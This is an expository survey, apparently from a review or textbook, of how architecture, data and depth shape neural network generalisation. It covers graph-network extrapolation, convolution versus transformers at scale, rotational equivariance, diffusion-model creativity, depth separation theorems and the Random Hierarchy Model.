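### Extrapolation depends on which steps are built in

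The ReLU network that learned $y = x^2$ went wrong at $x = 10$ because it continued in a straight line. Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the predictions of ReLU networks outside the training range and found an almost perfect fit ($R^2$ above 0.99). More data from the same range would not fix the error, but supplying $x^2$ as the input would, because the target is a straight line in that input.

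The same idea explains why some networks extrapolate on much harder problems. A graph network operates on a set of nodes joined by edges, such as towns joined by roads. In each layer, a small MLP computes a message from every neighbour of a node, and the node combines these messages, usually by adding them up. One task on such graphs is to find the shortest distance from a starting town to every other town. The classic Bellman-Ford algorithm does this by repeating the update

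$$d_k(u) = \min_{v}\,\big[d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u)\big],$$

where $d_k(u)$ is the shortest distance to town $u$ using at most $k$ roads, and $w(v,u)$ is the length of the road from a neighbour $v$. If one neighbour is 3 km from the start along a 4 km road and another is 5 km from the start along a 1 km road, the answer is the smaller of 7 and 6.

The only nonlinear step here is taking the minimum. If the graph network takes the minimum of the messages, its MLP only has to learn to add two numbers, a linear function that it can extrapolate to much longer roads. If the network sums the messages instead, the MLP also has to learn the minimum, which it can do within the training range but not reliably beyond it.

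Xu and colleagues tested both designs on graphs with new sizes, structures and road lengths. The network that took minimums extrapolated well, but the one that used sums did not. The choice mattered much less on graphs like those in training, so ordinary test accuracy would have shown little of the difference. They call the principle linear algorithmic alignment. Under this principle, a network can extrapolate when its architecture or inputs contain the nonlinear steps, leaving only linear functions to learn. They proved it for a simpler task, finding the largest number of neighbours that any node has.

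The training data still matter. On that simpler task, errors were larger when every training graph was a ring, in which each node has exactly two neighbours. For shortest paths, networks extrapolated worse when trained on graphs with very few or very many edges than on graphs with a moderate number.

A review, *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022), notes that many of the successful extrapolation results follow this principle. Applying it requires knowing which nonlinear steps the task needs. In a third experiment by Xu and colleagues, on planets and other bodies moving under gravity, the network extrapolated better when the inputs included the gravitational term, computed from the masses and positions. Including this term added no new information but required knowing Newton's law.

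Depth sets a separate limit, because information crosses at most one edge per layer. A network with the right kind of layer still fails if the shortest path has more edges than the network has layers. This is one motivation for looped transformers, which can repeat a layer as many times as a problem requires.

### Convolution, attention and plain networks as data grow

A network that can learn from examples to ignore shifts in position may not need convolution. Plain MLPs are the hardest test of this idea. Bachmann and colleagues trained MLPs on the 50,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10 and reached at most 75.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. They then pre-trained a larger MLP on about 12 million labelled photographs from ImageNet-21k, a bigger version of ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. It reached 94.2%, or 95.5% when they combined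 its predictions for several altered copies of each test image.

Bachmann and colleagues' conclusion that scale can make up for a lack of inductive bias is only partly right, because they also used data augmentation, randomly cropping and flipping the training images and blending pairs of them. Pre-training one of their MLPs without augmentation cut its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 91.5% to 69.9%. The augmented data, rather than the architecture, therefore supplied the knowledge that a cropped or mirrored cat is still a cat.

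Augmentation doesn't fully replace a suitable architecture either. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) compared ResNet-18, a vision transformer and an MLP in contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image. ResNet-18 did best with every set of alterations used in training, followed by the vision transformer and then the MLP. Adding other alterations to cropping made almost no difference to the MLP's performance.

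Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared vision transformers with convolutional networks and concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". Transformers trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. After pre-training on 303 million images from Google's private JFT collection, the largest transformer reached 88.55% on ImageNet. A large convolutional network pre-trained on the same collection reached 87.54% and used about four times as much computation.

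But the convolutional network in that comparison was an older design. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) modernised it, and the new version matched or beat transformers of similar size. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues pre-trained a convolutional network called NFNet on about four billion images. It reached 90.4% accuracy, practically the same as the best transformers, with about as much compute as most of them used and much less than the largest.

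| Network | Pre-training images | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MLP (Bachmann and colleagues) | none | 31.7% |
| ResNet-18 (Bachmann and colleagues) | none | 69.7% |
| MLP (Bachmann and colleagues) | 12 million | 51.5% |
| ViT-L/16 (Dosovitskiy and colleagues) | 14 million | 85.3% |
| ViT-L/16 (Dosovitskiy and colleagues) | 303 million | 87.8% |
| Large ResNet (Dosovitskiy and colleagues) | 303 million | 87.5% |
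| ViT-G/14 (cited by Smith and colleagues) | 3 billion | 90.45% |
| NFNet-F7+ (Smith and colleagues) | 4 billion | 90.4% |

The rows differ in model size, computation and image resolution (the MLPs used only 64 by 64 pixel images), so small differences mean little. The gap between convolution and attention has closed at the largest scale, but plain MLPs were still far behind both at 12 million images, and none of these studies trained MLPs on more.

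Vision transformers also build in assumptions about images. They cut the image into patches and apply the same weights to each one, which Bachmann and colleagues count as a substantial inductive bias. The table therefore compares networks with two sensible sets of assumptions to networks with almost none. It doesn't directly measure transfer to unfamiliar data, because the networks were trained on ImageNet before being tested on it.

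### Exact symmetry or learned symmetry?

Molecules allow a cleaner test because physics fixes the symmetry exactly. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces on its atoms. A rotation-equivariant network obeys this law whatever its weights are, so its error is the same on a rotated molecule as on the original, even if every molecule in the training data had the same orientation. An unconstrained network has to learn the law from rotated copies of its training examples.

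*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compares equivariant and unconstrained transformers at predicting how rigid bodies move and collide. The equivariant models needed less data. Unconstrained models became as data-efficient when trained for long enough on rotated copies of the data, but the equivariant models still performed better at every computing budget tested.

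Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage can even grow with scale. They trained four types of network to predict energies and forces, using up to 34 million molecular structures, and fitted the error with

$$L(N, D) = A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the amount of data. The exponent $\beta$ was 0.31 for the unconstrained network and 0.75 for the one with the most detailed equivariant features. When data are the bottleneck, ten times more data therefore cuts the error by a factor of about 2 in the first case and 5.6 in the second. Penalising the unconstrained network for breaking the symmetry didn't improve how its error fell with computation.

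Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also compared deep, narrow networks with shallow, wide ones, all with about a million parameters. The unconstrained network got worse with more layers, while the equivariant ones kept improving up to about 12 to 16 layers.

*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes a trend in the opposite direction, towards unconstrained transformers trained on rotated data. Its main example is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules and dropped the equivariant design of AlphaFold 2. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) showed that an unconstrained network called PET matched or beat published reference models on several properties of molecules and materials, while needing less computation to run. PET broke the symmetry slightly, but larger versions broke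 it less.

Abbott and colleagues also explain how building in a correct symmetry can hurt, because the practical way of enforcing it can exclude functions that the task needs. Equivariant networks describe an atom's surroundings with a series of terms that capture increasingly fine variation with direction. The computation required rises so steeply with the order of the terms that designers cut the series off, rarely going beyond the fourth order. But when an atom has six neighbours arranged as an octahedron, every directional term below the fourth order is exactly zero, so a network that stops at the third has no directional information about that atom. In tests on slightly distorted gold crystals, networks that had to build high-order parts of the answer from lower-order terms could fit the training structure, but on new structures they often did no better than predicting zero.

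The dispute is still open. *Zatom-1* (2026), which presents an unconstrained model for molecules and materials, reports that an equivariant version learned faster and scored higher on molecular tasks. A tutorial, *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), points out that equivariant models can improve faster with more data but start out worse, so data augmentation sometimes works better when data are scarce, contrary to the usual expectation. Much of the disagreement is about compute and how well particular designs work. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, for example, tested on held-out molecules from the same data set. A test on orientations missing from the training data would favour exact symmetry much more clearly, but rotated copies are so easy to make that few developers would face that situation.

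### How image generators produce new images

Locality and equivariance can also explain why some networks create images that they never saw. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from training images. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. A perfect solution to its training task would never produce anything new. Given a noisy image $\phi$, the best possible guess at the original is an average of the training images $x_i$ with weights

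$$W_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi - a x_i\|^2}{2(1-a^2)}\right),$$

where $a$ rises from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). As the noise fades, the closest training image takes nearly all the weight, which pulls $\phi$ closer still, and the process ends in a copy of that image.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, worked out what a diffusion model generates if its network is convolutional. Because of locality, the network can compare only the small patch around each pixel with patches from the training images, so distant parts of the picture can come to match different training images. Because of equivariance, the network has no information about where a patch is, so it can also match each patch to training patches from other positions. The generated image is a mosaic of training patches in a new arrangement.

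Their simplest example has a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. A perfect denoiser could return only these two. If the denoiser instead computes each pixel from only the 3 by 3 patch around it, denoising can end in any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. A picture with a black left half and a white right half is allowed, since a pixel on the boundary has six pixels of its own colour in its patch and three of the other, but a single black pixel on a white background is not. The number of allowed pictures grows exponentially with the size of the image.

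*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the argument to models of images whose pixels take a fixed set of values, and uses a count to show why it works. There are $2^{784}$ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, but only $2^9 = 512$ patches of 3 by 3, so a modest training set can cover most of the patches even though it contains almost none of the images.

The theory also predicts individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained convolutional networks and compared the resulting images, after adjusting the formula's patch size at each stage to match the networks. On four data sets of small images, the median $r^2$ between predicted and actual images ranged from about 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the data set and the network. The formula also reproduced typical mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the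 last stages of generation, each pixel depends only on a patch about five pixels wide, so a leg can start to form in one part of the picture regardless of how many there already are.

Self-attention breaks the assumption of locality, and the theory then fits less well. For a model with attention layers, the theory's median $r^2$ fell to 0.77, but a perfect denoiser predicted the same images much worse, at 0.48. Where the theory predicted a mosaic, the model with attention often produced a recognisable object. This suggests that attention supplies some of the long-range coherence that local patches lack, but no comparable theory explains how.

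Architecture is only part of the explanation. Marion and Wu (2026) argue in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that large diffusion models avoid copying their training images mainly because training stops early enough. They trained U-Nets, a common type of convolutional network for image generation, on between 2,048 and 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. The networks produced new images at first, and the number of training steps before they began to copy grew in proportion to the number of training images. Commercial models use such large data sets that nobody trains them for long enough to reach that point. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and larger networks all gave better images before copying began, but the larger networks started copying sooner.

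The two accounts are compatible, but the second limits the first. A network that eventually copies its training images must be able to represent them, so locality can't strictly prevent it from copying. The U-Nets that Kamb and Ganguli tested could in principle use the whole image at every step, and one trained on photographs of faces had apparently learned to use position within the image. For networks like these, it seems more likely that gradient descent simply finds local rules first. Marion and Wu did not vary the architecture, so their experiments can't show how much it contributes.

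The new images are out of distribution as wholes, but every small part resembles parts of the training images. None of this shows that the new images are correct in any wider sense.

### Combining different kinds of layer

Convolution and attention have different strengths, so researchers have tried combining them. Dosovitskiy and colleagues fed the output of a convolutional network into a vision transformer, which helped small models slightly but gave no benefit in larger ones. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined the two kinds of layer more closely and matched the largest original vision transformer's ImageNet accuracy of 88.55% after pre-training on a data set 23 times smaller. With about three billion images it reached 90.88%, less than half a point above the best pure transformer of the time. The combination therefore mainly reduced the amount of data needed. Like the other ImageNet scores, these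 are in-distribution results, so they are evidence about learning rather than transfer.

Some language models mix attention with recurrent layers, which read a text in order and carry forward a summary of fixed size. Attention keeps every earlier word available, but its memory use grows with the length of the text, while a recurrent layer's does not. Mixing the two therefore takes less memory on long inputs than using attention alone, but it doesn't by itself make the answers right at lengths the model never trained on.

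Out-of-distribution gains are easier to demonstrate when the layout of the network mirrors the structure of the task. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, used functions of the form

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \chi\big[\psi_1(x_1) + \psi_2(x_2)\big],$$

which process each input separately before combining them. One was a bell-shaped hill, $\exp[-2(x_1^2 + x_2^2)]$. The networks trained only on points where $x_1$ and $x_2$ had the same sign and then faced points where the signs differed. This is a test of compositional generalisation.

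A modular network, which processed the two inputs in separate blocks before combining them, had almost the same error on the new points as on familiar ones. Its blocks had learned the component functions, $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, up to scaling and a constant. A fully connected network fitted the training region but did much worse outside it. A network with nearly the same layout as the modular one, but with a first hidden layer that mixed the two inputs, also did much worse outside the training region. The results were similar for randomly generated wave functions.

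Even with the right layout, the modular network learned the wrong rule in two or three of every 20 random starts. In one such solution, the blocks compute $x^2$ with the sign of $x$ attached, and the last part of the network ignores the sign of their total. At $(0.5, 0.5)$ this gives 0.37, the same as the true function. At $(0.5, -0.5)$ the two terms cancel and it gives 1, while the true value is still 0.37. The wrong solution matches the true function everywhere in the training region, so the training data can't distinguish them, as in the blue square problem, even though the network already has the correct modules.

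Qian and colleagues also tried to make an ordinary network discover the modules itself. They succeeded by adding noise that grows with a unit's activity, and also by penalising large activations that feed into large weights. Both methods work because mixing unrelated signals lets noise from one disturb the other. But the number of examples needed grew exponentially with the number of inputs. They roughly estimate that if learning a function of one input takes $m$ examples, discovering that a task splits into $D$ separate functions takes on the order of $D m^D$. With $m = 10$ and four inputs, that is about 40,000 examples, compared with about ten for a network whose modules already match the task.

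## What can a deep network compute that a shallow one of reasonable size cannot?

A network with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between the input and the output, can in principle approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to within any chosen tolerance everywhere in that region. George Cybenko, Ken-ichi Funahashi, Kurt Hornik and others proved versions of this result, the universal approximation theorem, in the late 1980s. It holds for ReLU and every other standard activation function that is not a polynomial. But the theorem puts no useful limit on how wide the layer has to be, so the argument for depth is about how large a shallow network would need to be.

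### Folding a line ten times

The simplest example has one input. Between 0 and 1, two ReLU units make a tent:

$$t(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12).$$

Two units can compute a tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from ½ to 1. Feeding its output into a second copy produces two tents, because the second copy receives every value from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval and the same values in reverse over the second half. Each further copy doubles the number of tents, so $k$ copies produce $2^k$ straight pieces with only $2k$ units.

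The output of a network with one hidden layer is a weighted sum of units that each bend at one point, so $N$ units give at most $N+1$ linear pieces. The deep network doubles the number of pieces with each layer. For $k = 10$, it produces 1,024 pieces with 20 units, while a shallow network needs at least 1,023 units to produce as many.

This construction comes from *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015), which also shows that a shallow network of reasonable size can't come close to matching it. Telgarsky placed $2^k$ points along a line and labelled them alternately 0 and 1. A function with few pieces can't switch between 0 and 1 often enough to match the labels. With $k = 43$, a network with two units in each of 86 layers labels every point correctly (this version uses two layers per fold). Any network with two layers of up to 524,288 units each gets at least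 a sixth of the points wrong. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) proves a more general result. For any $k$, there are networks with about $k^3$ narrow layers that a network with about $k$ layers can't approximate unless it has on the order of $2^k$ units.

The sawtooth is an extreme function, however. After ten folds its slope is 1,024, so the output goes from 0 to 1 when the input moves by less than a thousandth. Gradient descent tends to learn such high frequencies last, so the sawtooth is probably unlike the functions that networks learn from real data.

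### One extra layer

Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, found a much less steep function for which one extra layer makes an exponential difference to the width required. They count the output as a layer, so their two-layer networks have one hidden layer and their three-layer networks have two. Their function depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. In a three-layer network, the first hidden layer can approximate the square of each coordinate, and the second can apply a function of one variable to the sum of the squares. For $d$ inputs, a width of about $d^{19/4}$ is enough.

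In a two-layer network, each hidden unit varies along one direction of the input and is constant along all the others. The target oscillates equally in every direction, and the number of directions the units must cover grows exponentially with $d$. Eldan and Shamir proved that every two-layer network narrower than $ce^{cd}$, for some constant $c > 0$, has a mean squared error of at least $c$, however large its weights are.

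For the next ten years, nobody could prove an exponential gap between, say, three layers and four. Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, proved one for every pair of neighbouring depths. For each $k \geq 2$ there is a function that a network with $k+1$ layers computes with a width of order $d^4$, while any network with $k$ layers and a width of at most

$$\frac{2^d}{2d(k-1)}$$

has a mean squared error of at least 1/24. With 100 inputs and three layers, that limit is about $3 \times 10^{27}$ units.

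The proof places $2^d$ tiny copies of a hard function in the input space, positioned so that no flat boundary cuts through more than $d$ of them. Each ReLU unit in the first layer is linear except at one flat boundary. If the first layer is narrow, its boundaries miss most of the copies, and the layer is linear on each copy they miss. The network must then compute the hard function on those copies with one layer fewer. Repeating the argument removes the layers one at a time.

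These functions are not natural either, because their inputs lie exponentially far from the origin, and moving the inputs closer would make the functions exponentially steep. *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) explains why better examples are hard to find. Proving an exponential gap between networks of depth four or more and deeper ones, for well-behaved functions and inputs, would settle problems about logic circuits that have been open for decades. The lack of such proofs is therefore not evidence that depth is useless for ordinary functions.

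There is some evidence, though, that depth matters less for functions that change at a bounded rate. Safran cites a result by Hsu and colleagues showing that one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate such functions to any fixed accuracy when the inputs are spread evenly over a cube.

The maximum of $d$ numbers is a more natural test. A deep network can compare the numbers in pairs, using $\max(a,b) = b + \text{ReLU}(a-b)$, and keep the larger of each pair until one number remains, which takes about $\log_2 d$ rounds. Safran's earlier paper, *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (2026), proves that a network of fixed depth needs a width that grows faster than $d$ to compute the maximum exactly. The proven gap is still far from exponential.

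### Functions built from small parts

In *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2016), Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues describe a broad class of functions that should favour depth. Each is built from subfunctions that take only a few inputs, a structure now known as compositional sparsity. With eight inputs and two per subfunction, one example is

$$f = h_7\big(h_5(h_1(x_1,x_2),\,h_2(x_3,x_4)),\; h_6(h_3(x_5,x_6),\,h_4(x_7,x_8))\big).$$

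To approximate an arbitrary function of $m$ inputs to within an error $\varepsilon$, a shallow network needs about $\varepsilon^{-m/r}$ units, where $r$ is the function's smoothness (the number of times it can be differentiated, with bounded results). The number of inputs appears in the exponent, which is the "curse of dimensionality". A deep network with the same tree structure as $f$ avoids it, because it only has to approximate $d-1$ functions of two inputs each:

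$$\text{deep: } (d-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2/r} \qquad\qquad \text{shallow: } \varepsilon^{-d/r}.$$

For $d = 8$ inputs, $r = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the deep network needs about 70 units and the shallow one about 10,000, ignoring constants. For 16 inputs, with the same $r$ and $\varepsilon$, the counts are about 150 and 100 million.

The constants can matter because each stage of a deep network can amplify the errors of earlier stages. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) gives a bound on the total error. If ten stages each add the same small error and can double any error they receive, the bound is 1,023 times the error that one stage adds.

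The shallow figure also applies only to the hardest functions of eight inputs. Tree-structured functions are a small subset of all functions, and some are easy for a shallow network. Adding eight numbers has a tree structure, but a shallow network can do it with two ReLU units. Poggio and colleagues prove a gap between deep and shallow networks for certain families of compositional functions, but acknowledge that they have no proof for one of their main examples, a polynomial raised to the power 1,024.

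They also ran an experiment on CIFAR-10 that separates two of the assumptions in convolution, local connections and shared weights. One five-layer network used the same filters at every position, as usual, and another used different filters at each position. Both did much better than fully connected networks with two or five layers. Combining small neighbourhoods into larger ones therefore seems to matter more here than sharing weights, and five layers without that structure were not enough.

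### Does every useful function have this structure?

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* that every efficiently computable function has this structure, so requiring it is hardly a restriction. A function is efficiently computable if the number of steps a computer needs to compute it grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the input.

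The argument starts from a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. At each step, what happens to a cell of the tape depends only on a few nearby symbols and the machine's current state. Each step can therefore be written as a row of small logic gates, and together the rows form a circuit of polynomial size with at most three inputs per gate. ReLU units can compute these gates exactly. For inputs of 0 and 1, "$x$ and $y$" is $\text{ReLU}(x+y-1)$ and "not $x$" is $1-x$. Replacing every gate this way gives a deep network of polynomial size.

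The argument is correct, but it doesn't explain the success of actual deep networks. The required depth can grow with a program's running time, so a program that takes a million steps might need about a million layers, and the proof doesn't show that 50 or 100 are enough.

A property shared by all efficiently computable functions, including encryption, also can't explain why networks learn some of them and not others. Danhofer and colleagues point to a 1986 result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, as modern cryptography assumes, then no efficient algorithm can learn every polynomial-size circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs.

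*A Perspective: Sparse Compositionality and Efficiently Computable Intelligence* (Poggio, 2026) nevertheless argues that compositional sparsity also explains why training works, because it keeps the number of parameters from growing exponentially. But having few parameters doesn't guarantee that training will work, since the unlearnable circuits are small too. The paper is more convincing in its narrower claim that each part has few inputs and is easy to learn separately if the training data reveal the intermediate results. Worked solutions in mathematics reveal them, whereas a photograph labelled "cat" gives only the final answer. Researchers use artificial data such as the Random Hierarchy Model to study whether a network can discover the parts from final answers alone.

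### What extra layers add to a transformer

For transformers, theorists usually ask how many layers a task needs as the input gets longer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) recommends comparing transformers to logic circuits, because a transformer performs a fixed number of parallel steps however long its input is. The relevant circuits also have a fixed depth, and can use majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that a transformer with a constant number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, even if its width grows polynomially with the input length. Extra width lets the transformer hold more intermediate values but doesn't add steps.

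This class probably doesn't include the task of deciding, from a list of roads, whether two towns are connected. *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that this depends on a common but unproved conjecture about TC⁰. If the conjecture holds, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the task for maps of every size unless it writes out intermediate steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer can determine whether a route connects two towns if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. This holds even for a looped transformer, which reuses the same layers. The usual method doubles the distance covered in each round. Once the model has computed which pairs of towns are at most four roads apart, it can find the pairs at most eight roads apart by checking whether some town is within four roads of both. Ten rounds cover routes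 of 1,000 roads, whereas a graph network would need 1,000 layers, one per road.

Fewer layers are probably not enough. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, compare a transformer to many computers that work in parallel and exchange messages in rounds. On sparse maps, every known method for this task needs a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the number of towns, and researchers conjecture that no method can do better. If the number of layers can instead grow with the number of steps in a computation, the gate-by-gate construction gives a network for every efficiently computable function.

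These limits apply to inputs of unlimited length, so a model with enough layers may never reach them in practice. Merrill and Sabharwal also studied tasks that require keeping track of a changing state, such as following a ball under one of five cups while someone shuffles them. They calculated that 32 layers are enough for sequences of 107 symbols, and 80 layers for about 440,000. This assumes an idealised form of attention that ignores all but the highest-scoring tokens, and weights that make good use of every layer, which a trained model may not do. But when they trained transformers on such tasks, the depth needed for training to succeed closely matched the theory.

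Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied the harder task of finding a route. The input lists each one-way road as a starting town followed by a destination. Their transformer uses depth-first search, moving to an unvisited neighbouring town if there is one and otherwise going back a step. It writes down each town as it goes, so its output shows where it has been.

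Two layers can do this efficiently. The first copies each starting town into the next token, so each destination is stored with its starting town. The second finds the roads that leave the current town and picks an unvisited destination. A single layer can't match the pairs first and search them afterwards, so it has to carry far more information at once. Ma and Sojoudi measure a layer's size as the number of attention heads times the width times the bits of precision. For $N$ towns with many roads, one layer needs a size of order $N^2$, while two layers need order $N \log N$. With 1,000 towns, those sizes are roughly a million and ten thousand, ignoring constants.

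More layers let the model look ahead before choosing a road. With $k \geq 3$ layers, it can check what lies within $1 + 2^{k-3}$ roads, which is five roads for five layers and 129 for ten. Looking ahead should help the model avoid dead ends, but the paper does not prove that doing so shortens the search in the worst case.

### Expressible but unlearnable

Results such as Telgarsky's and Eldan and Shamir's show that depth adds capacity, and *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes them as solid theoretical justification for using deep architectures. But training may not be able to use that capacity. Even shallow networks can express functions that are hard for them to learn. As Eldan and Shamir note, one hidden layer with about as many units as inputs can compute whether an odd number of binary digits are 1. This function is notoriously hard to learn by gradient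 descent.

The fractal patterns that Malach and Shalev-Shwartz studied show how this happens with functions that need depth. The simplest is the Cantor set, which is made by starting with a line segment and repeatedly removing the middle third of every remaining piece. The network has to classify each point as removed or remaining. A deep network can do this with a few units per layer by folding the pieces on top of each other, much as in the sawtooth. A network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many units.

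Suppose all the negative examples come from gaps that appeared in the last round. Every example then lies inside one of many tiny intervals. After 20 rounds, these intervals cover only 0.03% of the original segment, so the output of a unit with random starting weights is very unlikely to bend inside any of them. The network's output is therefore a straight line across each interval, where positive and negative examples are mixed evenly, and the gradient is practically zero. As a result, training makes almost no progress, and the error stays at 50%.

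Training worked much better when Malach and Shalev-Shwartz spread the negative examples evenly over the rounds. On a two-dimensional version with five rounds and 50,000 training examples, a wide five-layer network made almost no errors, and deeper networks beat shallower ones. Accuracy dropped sharply as they moved the examples towards the finest gaps. The pattern was similar for most of the other fractals they tried, but for the Sierpinski triangle the position of the examples made no difference once the network was wide enough.

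They conjecture that if shallow networks can barely beat guessing on a task, gradient descent will fail to train a deep network on it too. If so, the strongest depth separations are the least relevant to practice, and depth helps mainly on tasks that a shallow network can already get partly right. The conjecture is compatible with separations in which the shallow network does much better than guessing. Safran mentions that researchers have found functions that separate two-layer networks from three-layer ones and that deeper networks can learn.

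The form of the training data also matters. Ma and Sojoudi proved that a two-layer transformer learns to carry out depth-first search when trained with an idealised form of gradient descent on examples that show each step of the search and follow a specially designed curriculum.

The depth separations all compare networks on a fixed region or a fixed distribution, and leave open how the networks behave on out-of-distribution inputs. With ten folds, for example, the sawtooth network produces 512 teeth between 0 and 1 and returns 0 everywhere else, whether or not the pattern should continue. The results on transformers do cover inputs of any length, but most of them prove only that suitable weights exist, and training on short inputs may lead to different weights. Ma and Sojoudi's learning theorem comes closest to addressing transfer, since it covers graphs that were not in the training data,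 but it applies only to two layers and doesn't show that more depth would improve transfer.

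## How do deep networks learn a hierarchy from examples, and how many do they need?

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's fractals show that a deep network can be able to express a layered pattern and still fail to learn it. To find out when learning succeeds and how many examples it takes, researchers needed a task with many levels that gradient descent can learn. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced one, the Random Hierarchy Model.

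### An artificial language with random rules

The Random Hierarchy Model generates each input from its label, much as a grammar generates a sentence. It starts with one of $n_c$ class labels and replaces it with a row of $s$ symbols. It then replaces each of those with $s$ symbols from a lower level, and so on. After $L$ rounds the result is a string of $s^L$ symbols, which is all the network receives. Each label or symbol has $m$ replacement rules, and the generator picks one at random every time. The researchers also choose the rules at random, but only once, before generating any data.

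For example, suppose $s = 2$ and the symbol A can become "bc" or "db". These pairs are synonyms, because swapping one for the other never changes the label. No two symbols share a replacement, so each pair has only one parent. Someone who knew the rules could therefore solve the task from the bottom up, replacing each pair with its parent and halving the length of the string each time until only the label was left. The network is not given the rules or the intermediate symbols.

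With 8 classes, 8 symbols at each level, $m = 8$, $s = 2$ and $L = 3$, each input has 8 symbols. All 64 pairs are in use, so every one of the $8^8$, or about 16.8 million, possible strings can occur. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks need about

$$P^* \approx n_c m^L$$

training examples. Here that is $8 \times 8^3 = 4{,}096$, or one in every 4,096 possible strings. A fourth level would double the length of the input and raise the number of examples eightfold, to 32,768, while the number of possible strings would rise to about $3 \times 10^{14}$. The number of examples grows as a fixed power of the input length (the cube, in this case), whereas the number of possible inputs grows exponentially.

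### How labels reveal synonyms

A label can influence a pair at the bottom of the tree only through the pair's parent. Synonyms have the same parent, so under any given label they appear equally often. Pairs with different parents usually appear at different rates, because the random rules make some symbols more common under some labels than under others. A learner can therefore find synonyms by counting how often each pair occurs with each label at a given position and grouping the pairs whose counts match.

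The number of examples needed depends on how large these differences are. In the example above, there are $8^3 = 512$ ways to get from a given label to the first pair of the string. They lead to 64 different pairs, so each pair can arise in about 8 ways on average. Because the rules are random, this number varies by about $\sqrt{8}$, or 35%, from pair to pair, and that variation is the signal. In a training set of $P$ examples, about $P/512$ have a given label and a given first pair, and this count has a random error too. With 4,096 examples the count is about 8, so the error is also about 35%, and the signal starts to become visible. In general, with $v$ symbols per level, signal and noise are equal when

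$$\left(\frac{m^L}{mv}\right)^{-1/2} = \left(\frac{P}{n_c m v}\right)^{-1/2},$$

which gives $P = n_c m^L$. Each extra level puts another choice among $m$ rules between the label and the bottom of the tree, which dilutes the signal and multiplies the number of examples by $m$.

Gradient descent does this counting automatically. Cagnetta and colleagues worked out the first training step of a simplified two-layer network that sees only one pair. The step changes a hidden unit's response to the pair $\mu$ by an amount proportional to

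$$\sum_{\alpha} a_\alpha \left(\frac{N(\mu;\alpha)}{P} - \frac{1}{n_c}\,\frac{N(\mu)}{P}\right),$$

where $N(\mu)$ is the number of training examples that contain the pair, $N(\mu;\alpha)$ is the number that also have label $\alpha$, and $a_\alpha$ is the unit's random output weight for that label. With enough examples, synonyms have nearly equal counts, so the unit learns to respond to them in the same way.

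In a deep network, the next layer then receives almost the same vector for all eight synonyms, so its input effectively represents their parent symbol. It can group pairs of parent symbols in the same way, one level further up the hierarchy. Each layer discards which synonym appeared and passes on a more abstract representation.

### What trained networks do

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula by training convolutional networks with $L+1$ layers, all trained together by ordinary stochastic gradient descent. They counted a task as learned when the test error fell to a tenth of the error from guessing. The number of examples needed was close to $n_c m^L$ and did not depend on the number of symbols. Fully connected networks with more than $L$ layers gave similar results, so the local windows and shared weights of convolution were not essential.

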